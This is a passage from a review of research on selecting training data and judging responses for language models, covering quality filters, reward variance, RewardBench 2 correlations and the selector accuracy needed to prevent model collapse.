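| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| Most variable confidence | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 30.6 |
| Random | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| One example per cluster | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
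| All the data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Selecting 1% of the data by perplexity or by variable confidence drastically lowered the student's BBH score. The cluster method beat random selection, mostly by small margins, in 11 of the 15 comparisons on Tülu 3 and tied in one. Even with 25% of the data, the student was much worse at coding than one trained on all of it.

A quality filter can also make a dataset less varied, as *AlpaGasus* did when it discarded most of Alpaca's coding examples. Picking the best example from each cluster could counter this. Pandia and colleagues picked the one with the highest perplexity, which brought no gain and sometimes did harm, but they did not try selecting by quality score.

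### Predicting which dataset will work best

Quality scores have also been poor predictors of the value of whole datasets. For *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained three student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on public datasets, comparing 8 to 14 datasets in each of six subjects. They checked whether 18 measures could have predicted the students' results. The measures included a reward model, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the four QuRating scores, each averaged over a dataset's examples.

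No existing measure was reliable in every subject. QuRating's score for required expertise did well in maths and science but failed on general text and medicine. Some measures reversed direction between subjects or base models, so following them would have meant choosing the worse dataset. The best predictor was the researchers' own measure of how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset from the same subject. Its correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86 in maths, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but it was weak in finance and law.

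The test favoured that measure, because the candidates for most subjects were largely general-purpose datasets, and identifying the ones about maths helps a lot in predicting maths scores. The samples were also small, and with eight datasets a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. A score that can't rank whole datasets may still be useful for ranking the examples within one. The researchers didn't test any prompted judges.

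### Ratings and true/false verdicts

A more direct way to test the sceptics' claim is to vary a judge's accuracy and measure the effect on the model it trains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. They used each response's weighted rubric score as its reward.

The students had 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters and learned by reinforcement learning, with eight responses to each question. If all eight got the same reward, the student learned nothing from that question. The judges were Qwen2.5 3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained students. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

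| Change to the judge | Judge's accuracy | Results of the trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Rates each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in three of four settings with the small judge, lower in all four with the stronger one | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Gives its verdict before its critique | Highest of three formats in five of eight settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
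| Checks all criteria in one call instead of one at a time | Lower in seven of eight settings | Better in only 6 of 16 |

Using ratings instead of true/false verdicts made the stronger judge less accurate, yet its students did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties between responses, which gives the students more differences to learn from. With four equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow only five different rewards, while ratings from 0 to 10 allow 41. Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight settings.

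Ten wins in 16 is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce at least that many 23% of the time, and many of the differences were small. The other two changes support the usual view that a more accurate judge produces better students. Putting the verdict first generally improved both the judge and the students, and checking all the criteria at once generally made both worse. In this study, both the judge's accuracy and the number of distinctions it made therefore mattered.

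### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained this effect mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model's accuracy does not reflect how far apart its rewards are. The researchers measured this spread with the reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the responses the student is likely to write.

Suppose a student writes two responses equally often. One reward model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have the right order, so both are 100% accurate, but their variances are 0.09 and 0.0001. Razin and colleagues proved that, other things being equal, the time the student needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

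V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. In the example, this minimum is almost ten times as long for the second reward model. The student barely improves because it gets nearly the same reward whatever it writes.

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model as the standard of quality and trained five others to imitate it. The training pairs came from the student, an existing collection of other models' responses, or a mixture of the two. The researchers also made a version of the standard that ranked every response in the same order but with rewards closer together. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale so that differences in variance would not simply reflect different units.

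| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's responses | Accuracy on the existing collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the student's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing collection | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The standard with its rewards moved closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

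The student improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the standard. After one pass through the data, the student's improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the student's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

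The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. With imperfect reward models, the student's true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the student exploited their errors. No single reward model was best for every student, because a reward model that gives widely spaced rewards to one student's responses may give closely bunched rewards to another's.

These results apply to reinforcement learning, which uses the size of each reward. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so a developer keeps the same response whether two responses score 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.49. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection.

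In the table, however, the reward model trained only on the existing collection was 76.2% accurate on that collection but 58.7% accurate on the student's own responses. A developer who tested it as a filter only on the existing collection would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the student's responses.

### Benchmark scores and later results

Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning when they tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They had a Tülu 3 model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

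This is good evidence that more accurate reward models choose better responses. But the 113 models ranged widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less helpful for choosing between two good models. The researchers measured the chosen responses but did not train a student on them.

Seventeen of the reward models were used to train students by reinforcement learning. The original Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a Tülu model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse students, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced students at about the same level, close to that of the DPO model.

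Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. Results were worst when the reward model and the student were built from different models. The students started from Tülu 3 8B, while the reward models that failed were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training was enough to hurt results. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike the student's. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the finished reward model.

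### Choosing among more responses

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that judges picked better responses when they had more to choose from, which makes the sceptics' view hard to sustain. The model that wrote the responses stayed the same, and a judge chose the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40. The chosen response beat a single ordinary response in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the responses stayed about the same, so the gain came from the judges identifying better answers.

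These gains were measured at inference, and the researchers did not train a student on the chosen responses. Such a student might acquire some of the improvement, which is the purpose of rejection sampling. The conditions also favored the judges. Like the final grader, they scored responses against criteria written for each question, and one of the two judges came from the same model family as the grader. A filter for ordinary requests usually has no such criteria.

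### How accurate a selector needs to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained students on selected data to find out how good a selector has to be to prevent model collapse. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models learn from text that other models have generated.

They began with a simplified case in which each question has two possible answers and the supply of generated data is unlimited. Suppose a share p of the generated answers are wrong. The selector keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The filtered data then contain correct and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. The student learns the right rule if the correct answers are in the majority, which is true as long as p is below

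p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 0.5, so the student succeeds if fewer than half the answers are wrong. A selector that keeps 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones raises p* to 0.8, and a perfect selector raises it to 1.

This offers one explanation for the sceptics' results. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the student learns the right rule even without a filter, and a better selector adds nothing. If 60% are wrong, the student needs a filter, but one with a p* of 0.8 works as well as a perfect one. The theory describes an extreme case, though. In the simulations with limited data, better selectors generally did produce better students. A selector with a systematic error could also leave mostly wrong answers in one subject even if most of the filtered data were correct.

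In the first experiment outside these simulations, a model learned to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). After training on 200,000 examples, it answered 20.2% of problems correctly to within 1%. When the researchers kept its 50 most probable answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60.4% of problems. The most probable answer was right for only 19.2%, so the model often ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

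The researchers then trained new students on up to 10 million of the model's answers. Without a filter, the student did worse than the model that had generated the data, despite training on 50 times as many examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled the student's accuracy. The researchers also tested filters that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy rose steadily with p*, so a more accurate filter produced a better student. With 10 million examples, the student overtook the original model at a p* of about 0.65, which means rejecting only about 46% of the wrong answers.

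The second experiment tested whether a stronger model would be a better selector. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to summarise news on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. They selected from these summaries in three ways and trained new Llama 2 students on the selections. One selector compared each summary with the human one using Rouge-1, a measure of shared words. The other two kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, measured either by the Llama 2 model that had written them or by a version of Llama 3 that was better at summarising.

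Selecting with Llama 3 was no better than selecting at random, while Llama 2's choices produced a student that beat the original model. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not necessarily better at selecting them. But Llama 3 selected summaries by their low perplexity and was not prompted to judge their quality. Low perplexity shows only that the wording was predictable to the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama 3 was a poor match for text that Llama 2 had written.

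Comparison with human summaries was the best selection method at every selection size. A student trained on only the best eighth of the generated summaries, as ranked by this method, did better than one trained on the entire collection of human-written summaries, which was eight times as large. Random selection did not achieve this. The method probably benefited from using Rouge-1 to select the data, since the students were also graded with Rouge-1. A developer who already had human summaries would also have less need for generated ones.

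In both experiments, p* predicted which selector would produce the better student. A developer can estimate p* before training by labelling a sample of the candidates and counting how many good and bad ones the selector keeps.
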